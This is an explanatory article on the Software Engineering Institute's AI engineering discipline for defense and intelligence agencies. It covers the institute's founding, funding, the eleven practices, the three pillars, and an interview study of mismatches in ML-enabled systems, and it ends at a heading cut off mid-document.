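# The Software Engineering Institute's AI engineering discipline for defense and intelligence

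## The institute, its sponsors and the 2020 initiative

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War in recent official usage. It dates from 1984, when the Pentagon wanted help with software that kept arriving late and failing. Since 2019 its staff have been trying to develop and teach AI engineering, their name for practices that would let an ordinary engineering team build an AI system for a military or intelligence agency and know how far to rely on it. In 2020 the effort became a national initiative with money from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

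### A research center on a long contract

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, an FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. A university, nonprofit or company operates the center, and a government agency, called the sponsor, funds it and is responsible for its overall use.

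An FFRDC has a closer relationship with its sponsor than a normal contractor does. Its staff may see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data. In exchange, the center must work "with objectivity and independence", stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. The government does not intend the center to use this access to compete with private firms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's overhauled *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) gives FFRDCs their own subpart. The DoD sponsors ten of these centers, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *About the SEI*.

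Druffel, who directed the institute from 1986 to 1996, gives the fullest account of its founding in *A Technical History of the SEI* (2017). He describes a Pentagon that had led the world in applying computers but lost that lead in the 1970s. Its software had to respond to sensors and control hardware within milliseconds, so programmers wrote it in low-level languages, some used by only one military service. Procurement rules were based on the assumption that designers could settle the hardware first and adapt the software afterwards. Systems came in late and over budget, often on computers one or two generations old, and the department employed few people who knew how to do better.

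A joint task force proposed the institute in 1982. The government had not created a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) in twenty years, and resistance to a new one threatened to delay the larger software program that included the proposal. The Pentagon asked a panel of industry and university leaders to review the institute separately, and the panel strongly supported it. Seven universities or consortia bid, and in December 1984 Carnegie Mellon won a five-year contract worth $100 million.

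The new institute's main job was to get good techniques into use, with inventing them second. The planners wanted 60 percent of its core effort to go into technology transition, 20 percent into direct help for defense programs, and 10 percent each into research and education. Transition meant making a technique practical, writing the training material, demonstrating it in a real application, telling working engineers about it, and leaving companies and users in place to keep it going. Druffel says this takes substantially more time and effort than creating the technique. The percentages did not hold for long. Program offices began paying for help out of their own budgets, that work outgrew the rest, and in 2010 the DoD directed the SEI to spend its core money mainly on research.

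In 1984 people still argued over whether software development was engineering. Practitioners had few analytic techniques and no accepted body of practice, and hardly any university taught the subject. In a webcast on AI practices, the Software Engineering Institute (2022) compared its work to formalize AI engineering to what it had done for software engineering in the 1980s.

The SEI can advise, build prototypes, train people and publish, but it has no power to make a program office adopt a practice or to stop a contractor from fielding a model that fails a test. Its guidance becomes binding when somebody with authority writes it into a contract or a policy. This happened with its earlier maturity model for software, whose ratings government and defense contracts use widely, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial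 intelligence* (2025). According to Druffel, when the SEI works directly for defense programs, it may not compete with industry or other FFRDCs, or merely lend out staff to do what others could do.

### Models, data and testing

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning (ML), developers instead choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure alters those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. Nobody writes the rules the trained model follows, and usually nobody can work them out from the numbers afterwards.

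Suppose a model marks vehicles in overhead images. Its developers train it on thousands of images in which people have already marked the vehicles, hold some back, and count how often the model is right on those. The resulting score measures its accuracy on images of that kind. Operational data, the images the model receives once analysts use it for real work, may come from another sensor, season or country, and the score may be badly wrong for those images.

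The model is also only one component. Other software collects the images, resizes them, passes the model's output to a screen and records what the analyst did next. Together, these components form an ML-enabled system, which is a software system with at least one trained model as a component. Such a system can fail where its components connect, even if the model is good. A large language model (LLM) is a model that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text, code or actions in response to a prompt. The SEI's effort began before LLMs came into wide use.

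Defense engineers call the process of checking a system test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it meets its users' needs. The vehicle detector could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, it found as many vehicles as the specification demands but worked so slowly that analysts stopped using it.

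The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, explained in its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) why AI makes test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) harder. The Pentagon had traditionally tested a system in the final stages of development. The commissioners argued that passing a test at that point provides much less assurance for a trained model, because field data drifts away from laboratory data and the model's behavior in an unfamiliar environment is difficult to assure. They concluded that testing has to run through development, deployment and maintenance, and that engineers must evaluate and certify a system again when its use changes. They also conceded that many of the required test methods still needed substantial research.

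### The argument for a separate discipline

The phrase "AI engineering" reached Pentagon policy through the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department's leaders. In 2019, after a 15-month study that drew on more than 100 experts, the board proposed five ethical principles for military AI and twelve recommendations. The third recommendation in its *AI Principles* was to "cultivate and grow the field of AI engineering". Under the principle "traceable", the board also wanted the department's AI engineering discipline to be advanced enough that technical experts properly understood how their systems were developed and how they operated, with data sources and methods that others could audit.

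The board reasoned partly from history. People built bridges and handled chemicals before civil and chemical engineering were formal disciplines, and many unforeseen accidents followed. In the board's view, AI was at that earlier stage, and people were building large systems on practical applications that were often brittle. Separate recommendations called for research on reproducibility (whether a second team can get the same result from the same method), for reliability benchmarks and for stronger test procedures.

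The analogy is fair, but civil engineers could eventually calculate whether a beam would hold because they had a theory of materials and loads. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a trained model will behave on data unlike its training data. The NSCAI's admission about test methods supports this point. A discipline can still do a good deal without such a theory by recording assumptions, setting testable requirements and monitoring systems in service, and software engineering started from a similar position in the 1980s. These practices reduce the number of avoidable mistakes, but they do not by themselves provide assurance about how a model will behave on unfamiliar data.

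J. Michael McQuade, then Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research, was a member of the Defense Innovation Board and presented its AI ethics principles to his colleagues. GovCIO's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reports that he named the AI engineering recommendation as one of the four most important. The SEI later cited this recommendation as evidence of growing demand for the discipline, although a senior officer of its parent university had helped to make it. That connection does not make the recommendation wrong, and the board assigned the work to the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the military services' laboratories.

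In July 2020, the NSCAI endorsed an initiative that ODNI had recently launched with the SEI and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. The initiative's purpose was to build and carry out a research roadmap for AI engineering, covering system verification and validation, software engineering and information assurance. The commissioners wanted the DoD to adopt a common framework for testing AI, including requirements that engineers could verify, measures of robustness and rules for when to test again, and they named the initiative as an existing effort that would help. They gave it only one paragraph in a long document about laboratories, export controls and diplomacy.

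### What the initiative promised

On October 14, 2020, the Software Engineering Institute (2020) publicly announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering for defense and national security, with "funding and guidance" from ODNI. The institute's reason was that agencies were spending more and more on AI, and the systems they got were "often speedily deployed and difficult to replicate, verify, and validate".

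If a second team cannot replicate a model, nobody can tell whether its performance came from a sound method or from luck with one set of data, and an agency that needs the same capability elsewhere has to start again. If engineers cannot verify or validate the model, a commander has only the developer's word that it will work. The announcement offers no cases or figures to support its complaint, which was a judgment about the state of the field. The Defense Innovation Board had made much the same judgment a year earlier.

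In return for the funding, the SEI agreed to guide the development of a multi-year research and development roadmap and to create tools, practices, processes and methods. Matt Gaston, who directed the SEI's Emerging Technology Center, spoke of "leading a movement" and said the goals were AI that is scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered. The announcement gives no funding amount, end date or measure of success. It also names no partner besides ODNI, although the NSCAI had listed the Maryland laboratory as one three months earlier.

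Within a year, the SEI published a set of papers on the three goals, by then called the pillars of AI engineering. Executive Gov (2021), a news site on federal contracting, traced the papers to the ODNI-sponsored initiative. On July 1, 2021, the institute set up a permanent AI Division for the work, with Gaston as its director. Gaston had joined the SEI in 2011 after research posts at the National Security Agency and General Dynamics, and the new division grew out of the center he already ran.

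Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021) gives the definition of AI engineering that the institute has worked from. It describes a new field for researchers and practitioners that draws on software engineering, systems engineering, human-centered design and computer science to build AI systems "in accordance with human needs for mission outcomes". The definition covers the whole system and the people who use it, so a more accurate model counts as a success only if the mission goes better. It lists contributing fields and a purpose but sets no threshold for when an AI system counts as engineered. Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director, came closer to a test when he said the aim was to turn AI from "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" into something repeatable, scalable and reliable, since repeatability and reliability can be measured.

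### Who pays now

The DoD renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the SEI in June 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics put the value at $1.5 billion over five years, to June 2030, and reported that the Air Force awarded it without competition. The previous contract, from 2015, ran for five years with an option for five more, according to Carnegie Mellon. The $1.5 billion covers everything the institute does, including cybersecurity, software architecture and help with military purchasing. Neither the magazine's report nor the university's announcement gives a figure for AI.

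The SEI can fund AI work with core research money from the DoD or with payments from individual agencies for projects. The 2020 announcement called ODNI a sponsor in the everyday sense. Under the purchasing rules, the DoD is the sponsor, and an agency that pays for specific work without joining the sponsoring agreement is a "nonsponsor", which probably describes ODNI better. The Pentagon's research and engineering office has also become a direct partner. In 2023, it and the SEI started a center for measuring trust in AI systems, the first such hub led by a nongovernmental organization, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

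The national initiative still exists in name. A November 2023 university announcement and Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, on the 2025 contract, both describe the SEI as leading it. *Renewed Mission* does not mention ODNI. There is no obvious public sign of whether ODNI still pays for the work; intelligence agencies seldom publish spending at that level of detail.

No multi-year research plan under the initiative's name appears to be public, though the SEI may have delivered one to its sponsors privately. The closest public document is *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2024), from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. It reports on a two-day workshop that the SEI and a federal interagency group held at the National Science Foundation in June 2023, and gives its purpose as informing "a community strategy" for both fields. The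 report is a useful step toward an agenda, but it is not the roadmap that the NSCAI expected the initiative to build and implement.

### Independence from whom

Federal rules require an FFRDC to be objective but also make it dependent on its sponsor. Druffel describes a committee of senior defense officials and military officers that reviews and approves the SEI's strategy and annual program plan. A program manager from the sponsoring office guides the choice of core-funded projects and oversees the rest. Every five years, the Defense Department reviews the institute before deciding on its next contract. Carnegie Mellon University quotes its president, Farnam Jahanian, as saying at the SEI's fortieth-anniversary celebration that the institute would go on working "in lockstep with the DOD".

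Druffel treats this closeness as a merit. He argues that staff who never worked on real defense systems would not understand their problems, and that the SEI has never set its strategy alone, since officials, defense companies and university advisers also take part. An outside panel that reviewed the institute for the DoD in 1994 praised its contributions and endorsed renewal. This is a reasonable defense of the institute's relevance but a weaker one of its independence, because the sponsor commissioned the review and Druffel himself calls his history "necessarily SEI-centric".

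The SEI is much more independent of AI vendors than of its government sponsors. It sells no AI products and may not compete with the firms that do, so it has little reason to favor a vendor's model, and its access to proprietary data lets it see things that an outside academic could not. However, the DoD and the intelligence agencies choose what it studies and can decline to fund research that embarrasses them. The institute also has an interest in the success of a discipline it set out to found, so its reports that a method works carry less weight than the same finding from a team with no stake in the result.

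## The eleven practices and the three pillars

The SEI published its founding list of AI engineering practices in 2019, a year before it announced the national initiative. Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya wrote *AI Engineering* (2019) for decision makers on DoD projects and described eleven practices in about a paragraph each. They said the list came from their work in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI, but they described no projects and gave no data, so it amounts to advice from experienced engineers. In June 2021 the institute added three white papers, on human-centered AI, robust and secure AI, and scalable AI, which mostly described problems that researchers had yet to solve.

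### Familiar software problems, made worse

Horneman and colleagues start from the premise that an AI system is a software system. A team still has to design it for security, usability, reliability and speed, deliver it on time and plan for its whole life. In slides that cite the 2019 paper, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) called disciplined software engineering and cybersecurity "essential starting points" for adopting AI. According to Horneman and colleagues, AI then aggravates four problems that software teams already have:

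- Components, data, models and outputs are all uncertain, and engineers have to design for this.
- Parts of the system change at different speeds. A team may retrain a model every week while the software around it stays the same for a year.
- Data takes more money and labor, both at the start and for as long as the system runs.
- Verification, validation and security have to cope with ambiguity and with a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker can interfere.

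The underlying reason, according to *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (Gaston, 2021), is that nobody wrote a trained model's rules, so engineers have to study it by experiment, much as they would a new material.

### From choosing AI to maintaining it

The first practice is to decide whether to use AI at all. A team needs a well-defined problem, data from which a model could infer the answer, and some assurance that no simpler method would do. Horneman and colleagues warn that AI is often more complex and less efficient than the alternatives. For example, if a guard already counts the trucks entering a depot each day, and an agency needs only that number, the guard's count is a better choice than a model that searches aerial images.

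"AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" recommends including subject-matter experts, data scientists and data architects in the software team. An image analyst on the team, for example, could point out early that half the objects labeled as trucks in the training data are shadows. The paper also recommends that managers commit hardware, storage, expertise and time for the life of the system. It claims that teams "significantly underestimate resources needed nine out of ten times", but cites no survey for that ratio, which is probably a figure of speech.

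The entry on data is one of the longest. A change in file format can break the software that loads the data, an attacker can plant false examples in a training set, and a class of interest may have too few examples for the model to learn it. The SEI recommends automating most data management while keeping it visible to people. It also tells teams to choose algorithms that suit the job, regardless of popularity. Algorithms differ in the problems they can solve, the detail of their output, how easily people can interpret them and how well they resist manipulation. A team might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate vehicle detector if analysts could see which part of the image triggered each alert.

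For security, the SEI recommends building monitoring and countermeasures into the system and evaluating it continually, because attacks and defenses develop quickly. This advice still holds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating, and cites a mathematical proof by one of its own scientists in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026).

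Analysts' corrections are another way to monitor the model. Software should record them automatically where it can, and engineers should use them for retraining. Horneman and colleagues add, in one sentence, that teams must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine tells them. The problem deserves more attention, because if a tired analyst lets a false detection stand, the log may count it as correct, and the next round of training will reinforce the mistake.

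A model's output also takes more interpretation than most software's. The vehicle detector gives each detection a confidence score, such as 0.7, and somebody has to decide what score should trigger an alert, how to show uncertainty on the screen, and whether the mission can tolerate that much uncertainty.

The last practice treats ethics as both a design matter and a policy matter. Examples include privacy in data collection, the range of faces in facial recognition data and the use of autonomous military drones. Engineers can decide what data to collect, but it is up to the officials above them to decide whether a military service should use a detector to choose targets.

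### Why a small change spreads

Two of the practices, on versioning and on loose coupling, depend on a technical point that the 2019 paper states very briefly. In conventional software, components exchange data through an interface, a fixed agreement about format and meaning. An engineer can rewrite one component without breaking the others as long as the interface stays the same. A trained model also depends on the statistical pattern of the data it receives, and interfaces seldom specify that pattern. Horneman and colleagues call this dependence the "entanglement of data".

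Suppose another team updates the software that resizes aerial images, and the images come out slightly sharper. The file format is unchanged, so every interface check passes. The detector is also unchanged, but it was trained on softer images and now marks some shadows as trucks. Analysts correct a few of these errors, and their corrections go into the next training set, which mixes images from before and after the update. Meanwhile, a second model, which nobody has changed either, uses the number of detections to estimate activity at a base and shows a rise in traffic that never happened.

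Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together, so new examples of tanks can alter how the model handles buses. Engineers who retrain a model to fix one category therefore have to test the whole model again.

Loose coupling means each component depends as little as possible on the others, so engineers can extend or replace one without rebuilding the rest. The team could package the resizing code with the detector and release them only together. It could also check incoming images for changes in brightness or sharpness. These measures make a change easier to contain and repair, but the detector's output will still depend on its input, so the team also needs records.

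The SEI calls these records checkpoints. If an investigator asks in June why the system flagged a truck in March, the team needs the original image and the model that processed it. If engineers replace the model only occasionally, recording when each version was in service may be enough. If they update it continually, the system has to link each input to the exact model that handled it, and the team must decide how much of this to store and for how long.

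### Three white papers of open questions

The three pillars predate the national initiative. Gaston traced them to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security. When the white papers came out, Rachel Dzombak, who led the institute's AI engineering work, said they "state the open questions we see in the field" (Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*).

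The SEI defines human-centered AI as AI designed to work "with, and for, people". Its three focus areas are the context of use and how it changes, teamwork between people and machines, and critical oversight. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes context of use as the users, their tasks, the division of work between people and machines, and the situations that can arise, and recommends determining it through field observation and interviews. Smith (2022), in *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, took several open questions from the white paper about how people and an AI system learn that the context has shifted, keep the purpose of an operation clear, and adapt. Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, wrote that designers lacked guidelines for deciding how much oversight a system needs.

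Robust and secure AI should "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat". Its focus areas are the robustness of components and whole systems, design against modern security threats, and methods of testing and analysis. Gaston sorted attacks by whether they make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. He also noted that a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right outside the laboratory.

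Scalable AI should meet the "size, speed, and complexity of mission needs". The white paper covers the management of data and models, the algorithms and infrastructure that run them, and enterprise scalability, the SEI's term for an organization's capacity to develop and deploy AI across many projects. *Scaling the System*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, lists training data, records of the system's operation, requests to the model and training jobs as loads that can grow in an ML-enabled system. It also notes that engineers understand the principles of scalable design well and can buy distributed storage and computing as commodities. This makes scale the least distinctive of the three pillars, at least for systems that run in a data center. Scaling is harder on small devices. Gaston cited a 2018 OpenAI estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every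 3.4 months, and gave the Black Hornet Nano, a palm-sized reconnaissance drone, as an example of the opposite extreme.

Gaston also compared the pillars with a classification of 74 AI incidents by the Partnership on AI and a Georgetown University research center. The classification divides failures into problems of specification (the system did something its designers did not intend), robustness (its surroundings or inputs changed) and assurance (people could not adequately monitor or control it). The human-centered and robust pillars address these problems fairly directly. The scalable pillar has more to do with whether an agency can afford and operate a system.

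In a September webcast from the Software Engineering Institute (2022), Carol Smith, Carrie Gardner and Michael Mattarock discussed how to mature AI practice from the current body of knowledge. The webcast described the pillars as the starting point for formalizing the field. In an established profession, a body of knowledge sets out what practitioners must know and which methods have worked. The pillars, by contrast, are a list of topics, and the white papers describe gaps under each. A year earlier, SEI staff responding to NIST's plans for a framework on AI risk had acknowledged that much of AI implementation was "still in the artisan phase" (Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues, *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI*, 2021).

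The vocabulary of the three pillars was still in use in 2026. The Software Engineering Institute's March job notice, *AI Engineer* (2026), describes the AI Division's purpose in terms of robust, secure, scalable and human-centered capabilities. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, also uses the three pillars to describe the field. It adds that attention has moved from the performance of single models to orchestration (coordinating models and tools), document retrieval, data pipelines and governance.

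### A vehicle detector under each pillar

Under the human-centered pillar, the builders of the model that marks vehicles in aerial images would start by watching analysts work. Van Deusen and Dzombak suggest asking what problem the system solves and for whom, what a machine might do better or faster, and what happens if nobody uses it. The builders might learn that analysts find trucks easily in daylight and need help only with hazy images, which would change the data they collect. They would also need to know what harm each kind of error does and to whom, since a false alarm wastes minutes of an analyst's time but a missed launcher could get people in the field killed.

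The builders would then divide responsibility between the analyst and the machine. Smith wants people to be able to override, appeal and reverse a system's significant decisions, and wants designers to decide in advance who can report a problem and who can turn the system off. The screen should also show the detector's limits, so that analysts develop calibrated trust, meaning they rely on the detector about as much as its performance justifies.

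Under the robust and secure pillar, the builders would need better measures than accuracy. Gaston gave the example of image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. If vehicles cover 1 percent of an image, a model that finds no vehicles still labels 99 percent of the pixels correctly. Intersection over union divides the area where the model's marking and the true vehicle overlap by the total area the two cover. Here it equals zero, which reveals the failure.

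Engineers evaluate a detector that draws boxes by its precision (the share of its detections that are real vehicles) and recall (the share of real vehicles that it detects). Suppose the test images contain 200 vehicles and the model makes 180 detections, of which 150 are correct. Its precision is 150/180, or 83 percent, and its recall is 150/200, or 75 percent. Lowering the score needed for an alert usually raises recall and reduces precision. Dzombak and colleagues note that developers of object detectors usually report mean average precision, which summarizes this trade-off over many thresholds.

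The confidence scores need checking. A model is well calibrated if a fraction *c* of its detections with confidence *c* are correct. If the detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 detections and only 700 are correct, an analyst who relies on the score will be wrong three times as often as expected. The builders would have to repeat the test on images from other sensors, seasons and regions, and on images that an adversary has tried to manipulate.

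Under the scalable pillar, the builders would first calculate how much processing power the system needs. If 40,000 images arrive each day and the model takes six seconds to process each one, a day's images require 240,000 seconds of processing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the agency needs at least three processors running without a break, and more if images arrive in bursts. It also needs storage for images and corrections, and a way to track versions if ten sites each adapt the detector to their own terrain.

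### Where the pillars conflict

If commanders want the same detector on a small drone, the pillars start to conflict. Engineers can shrink the model to fit the drone's limits on size, weight and power, but a smaller model will often miss more vehicles and perform worse in haze. Generating explanations for the operator also uses computing power. Requiring a person to confirm each detection improves oversight but slows the system down. Gaston listed accuracy, robustness, computing cost, physical size, security and interpretability among the qualities a team must trade off.

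Robustness involves trade-offs even without hardware limits. Training a model on deliberately altered images is a common defense, but it often lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the research, covers trade-offs between robustness and other trustworthiness properties as a separate topic. The eleven practices contain similar conflicts. Retraining on user feedback helps the detector adapt, but it gives an intruder with an analyst's account a way to corrupt the training data. Keeping every image makes decisions traceable but creates a larger store of sensitive material to protect.

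Dzombak and colleagues at the SEI told NIST that addressing one risk "likely means creating new vulnerabilities and new systems tradeoffs", and they wanted organizations to consider the whole system at once. NITRD's 2024 report on the institute's joint workshop found that tools such as LLMs can hide trade-offs between what software does and how safe and secure it is, and called for research to make those trade-offs explicit.

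Neither the practices nor the pillars' definitions include a rule for settling such conflicts. No general rule could settle them, since a border survey and a missile warning system need different balances. But without a rule, a team can say it follows all three pillars while quietly giving up most of one. A reviewer would need to see figures for what the team gave up and know who approved it. MLTE, a later SEI process and tool for testing models, is partly meant for negotiating those figures.

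### What an outsider could check

Dzombak and colleagues argued that an organization can implement only the principles it can measure, quantitatively or qualitatively. In their example, accountability could mean a documented governance structure that assigns responsibilities by role. Some of the eleven practices meet this standard better than others. The 2019 paper contains no pass marks, so the table lists checks that a reviewer could reasonably devise.

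| Practice | What an outsider could inspect | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI only where it fits | A written comparison with simpler methods | Whether the comparison was fair |
| 2. Build a mixed team | Staff roles and time on the project | Whether programmers heed the experts |
| 3. Manage data | Sources, access logs, tests for gaps and tampering | Whether the data resembles future missions |
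| 4. Choose algorithms by need | Test results for the alternatives | How much accuracy to give up for interpretability |
| 5. Monitor and respond | Alerts, test dates, response times | Whether monitoring would catch a new attack |
| 6. Keep checkpoints | An attempt to reproduce an old result | How long to keep records |
| 7. Learn from users | Correction logs and the changes that followed | Whether users noticed the errors |
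| 8. Design for ambiguous output | Calibration results, trials with users | How much doubt the mission can bear |
| 9. Couple components loosely | A trial replacement of one component | How much future change to plan for |
| 10. Commit lasting resources | Budgets and staffing plans | Whether they will be enough |
| 11. Treat ethics as design and policy | Reviews and the names of those who decided | Whether the use is right |

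Checkpoints and loose coupling are the easiest to verify, because a reviewer can ask the team to reproduce an earlier result or swap out a component and see what breaks. For team makeup, resources and ethics, the documents would show that a step took place but little about how well it was done. In the talk *AI Engineering*, which shares its title with the 2019 paper, Dzombak (2021) singled out three practices: deciding whether to use AI, choosing the team and addressing ethics. These probably matter most at the start of a project, and they are among the hardest for an outsider to confirm.

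As one remedy, Dzombak and colleagues suggested to NIST a set of criteria resembling a maturity model, the kind of scale the SEI had long used to rate software organizations. Ratings would let an agency compare contractors on the same terms. But they would describe the organization rather than its products, and a well-run organization can still produce a detector that fails in snow.

### When an agency buys the model

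Horneman and colleagues left acquisition to later reports. Novak (2021) took up the subject for the SEI in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, before commercial LLMs became widespread and made it pressing. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, says in its *SAFEAI Full Report* that training an LLM costs so much that most organizations will acquire one instead, with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running it.

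The practices on data, algorithms and versioning, and the advice to retrain on user feedback, assume that a team trains its own model. An agency that uses an LLM through a vendor's service usually cannot inspect the training data for planted examples or missing groups. It can still control the documents and prompts it sends to the model, and it can build a private set of test questions from its own work. Instead of choosing an algorithm, it can use those tests to choose among vendors' models.

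Versioning is affected most, because a vendor may change a model without changing its name, and the agency's earlier test results then describe a version it no longer uses. The agency can ask in the contract for a fixed version and notice of changes, and it can log every prompt, setting and answer. If the vendor later withdraws the model, the agency can use the log to see what happened but cannot run the case again. The agency can use corrections from users to improve prompts, filters and the documents the system retrieves, but it can change the model itself only if the vendor offers further training.

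Other practices become more important with LLMs. Loose coupling lets an agency replace one vendor's model with another's, but engineers will have to repeat their tests because a prompt that works with one LLM may fail with the next. Ambiguous output becomes harder to handle because an LLM's text doesn't come with a confidence score, as a vehicle detector's results do, and an LLM can state a false answer as firmly as a true one. The practices on choosing a suitable problem, staffing the team, committing resources and considering ethics need little revision, though more of the budget goes to usage fees and repeated testing and less to training.

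An agency can recover some control by running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, on the agency's own computers. The agency can then freeze the version, keep complete logs and reproduce old results. It usually still cannot examine the training data, and it must secure and maintain the model itself.

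## Finding mismatched assumptions and testing models against system requirements

The eleven practices were based on their authors' experience. Around the time they appeared, other SEI researchers began gathering evidence about one problem behind them, which was that the people who train a model and the people who build the system around it often know little about each other's work. Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019) argued in *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* that such mismatches, along with the fragility of the models, severely limited what public agencies could do with machine learning. An interview study followed, and the SEI later helped build a testing tool for the same problem, Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt").

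### Twenty interviews about wrong assumptions

In an ML-enabled system, data scientists usually train the model, software engineers build it into a larger system, and operations staff run and monitor the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) defines an ML mismatch as a problem caused by a false assumption about part of the system when another group could have supplied the right information. Suppose a data scientist builds the vehicle detector on a powerful workstation, and nobody mentions that it will run on a laptop in a truck. The detector may be too slow to use, even though each group did its own job well.

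Between November 2019 and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 20 practitioners for an hour each. They asked for examples of mismatch, its consequences, and the information that would have prevented it. All the interviewees had experience developing or deploying operational systems. The researchers excluded people who had only built models for academic work or for standalone reports.

The researchers then divided each transcript into segments, one per example. Two researchers independently judged whether each segment described a mismatch, and a third discussed any disagreement with them until they reached a consensus. A segment counted only if somebody had made a false assumption and sharing information would have prevented the problem. The researchers left out problems within one group, such as engineers running different versions of Python, and problems that sharing information could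 not fix, such as a shortage of training data. Finally, two researchers gave each mismatch up to three labels for the parts of the system that the missing information concerned. They needed three rounds of labeling to agree.

These rules produce clear examples, but they also limit the study to mismatches that better communication would have prevented. The results describe what teams fail to tell one another, but don't estimate how many AI projects fail for that reason.

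### What teams had not told one another

Lewis and colleagues found 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of unshared information. The table gives each category's share of the 232 and the most common gap within the category.

| Category | Share | Most common gap, with its share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data (17%), tied with specifications and interfaces (17%) |
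| Operational environment | 16% | Logs, performance measures and user feedback from the running system (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | The business goals the model should serve (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where somebody collected the data (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages, tools and libraries (45%) |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics that would show whether the training data is suitable (37%) |
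| Training data | 6% | The steps that turned raw data into training data (62%) |

The trained model comes first on the list because it is the main thing data scientists hand over to software engineers. One engineer said they could never get a description of the model's components or a reasonable test to run on them. When data scientists did supply test data, it was often the wrong kind. A test of a model usually has to accept a range of answers or check that results come in the right order, rather than check for an exact answer as a conventional software test does. The data scientists' examples also left out bad inputs and inputs unlike the data the model had learned from (out-of-distribution inputs).

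The largest gap, with 20 examples, was missing information from the running system. A data scientist described being asked to investigate a bad prediction in production without the input that had caused it, which made the error impossible to reproduce. The SEI's practice of keeping checkpoints was meant to prevent this problem.

Another 34 examples arose because nobody had explained what the model was for. According to one data scientist, the assignment was often "hey, we have a lot of data. Go do some data science to it". The data scientist then had to define the problem as well as solve it, and might spend months improving a model that addressed the wrong problem.

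In one of the more technical mismatches, an engineer moved a model from the programming language R to Python and found that the results changed because the two languages handle decimal numbers differently. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such moves were common among their interviewees because many worked in government, where outside contractors develop the models.

Missing test cases and test data account for 14 of the study's 232 items, and adding the three categories about data brings the total to about 30 percent. These counts don't support Ozkaya's (2021) summary of the study in the slide deck *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?*, which said that mismatches over test cases and data made up the majority of the observed challenges. In slides for a defense industry conference, *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, Lewis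 (2024) accurately called the lack of test cases and data "one of the largest sources of mismatch".

### What each role wanted to know

To check the categories, the researchers sent a survey to the interviewees and asked them to pass it on to qualified colleagues. They received 31 responses, 15 from people they had already interviewed. Respondents rated how important it was to share each of 34 kinds of information, and they called most of them important or very important. Lewis and colleagues take this as validation, but it is weak because about half of the respondents were rating problems that they or their fellow interviewees had supplied, and survey respondents give up nothing by calling information important.

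The answers differed somewhat by role. All 16 data scientists rated the model's evaluation results as important or very important to share, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers. All 10 engineers gave that rating to test cases, to the model's assumptions and limits, and to guidance on interpreting its output. All five respondents in operations, management and other roles wanted to know what computer configuration the model needed, compared with 12 of the 16 data scientists and 7 of the 10 engineers.

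The paper suggests that these differing priorities help cause mismatches, because each group passes on what it would want to receive. This is plausible and matches the interviews, but the survey is too small to establish it. Most of the gaps between data scientists and engineers amount to one or two people, and in a group of five each person accounts for 20 percentage points.

Survey respondents rated information from the running system "not important" more often than anything else about the operational environment, although it was the largest source of trouble reported in the interviews. This is probably because almost nobody who runs these systems answered the survey. When the researchers asked interviewees to suggest operations staff, most could not name anyone in that role on their team. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but it may also be a finding, because a team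 without operations staff has nobody whose job is to notice when a model starts to fail.

The SEI had worked with all the interviewees before, and most were data scientists. The researchers tried to compensate by asking everyone about information they had failed to give as well as information they had failed to receive. Even so, the percentages describe this group, and the trained model may not account for 36 percent of another team's trouble. The list of categories is more useful than the percentages, because a project manager can go through it and ask who knows each item.

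### Descriptors that a computer can compare

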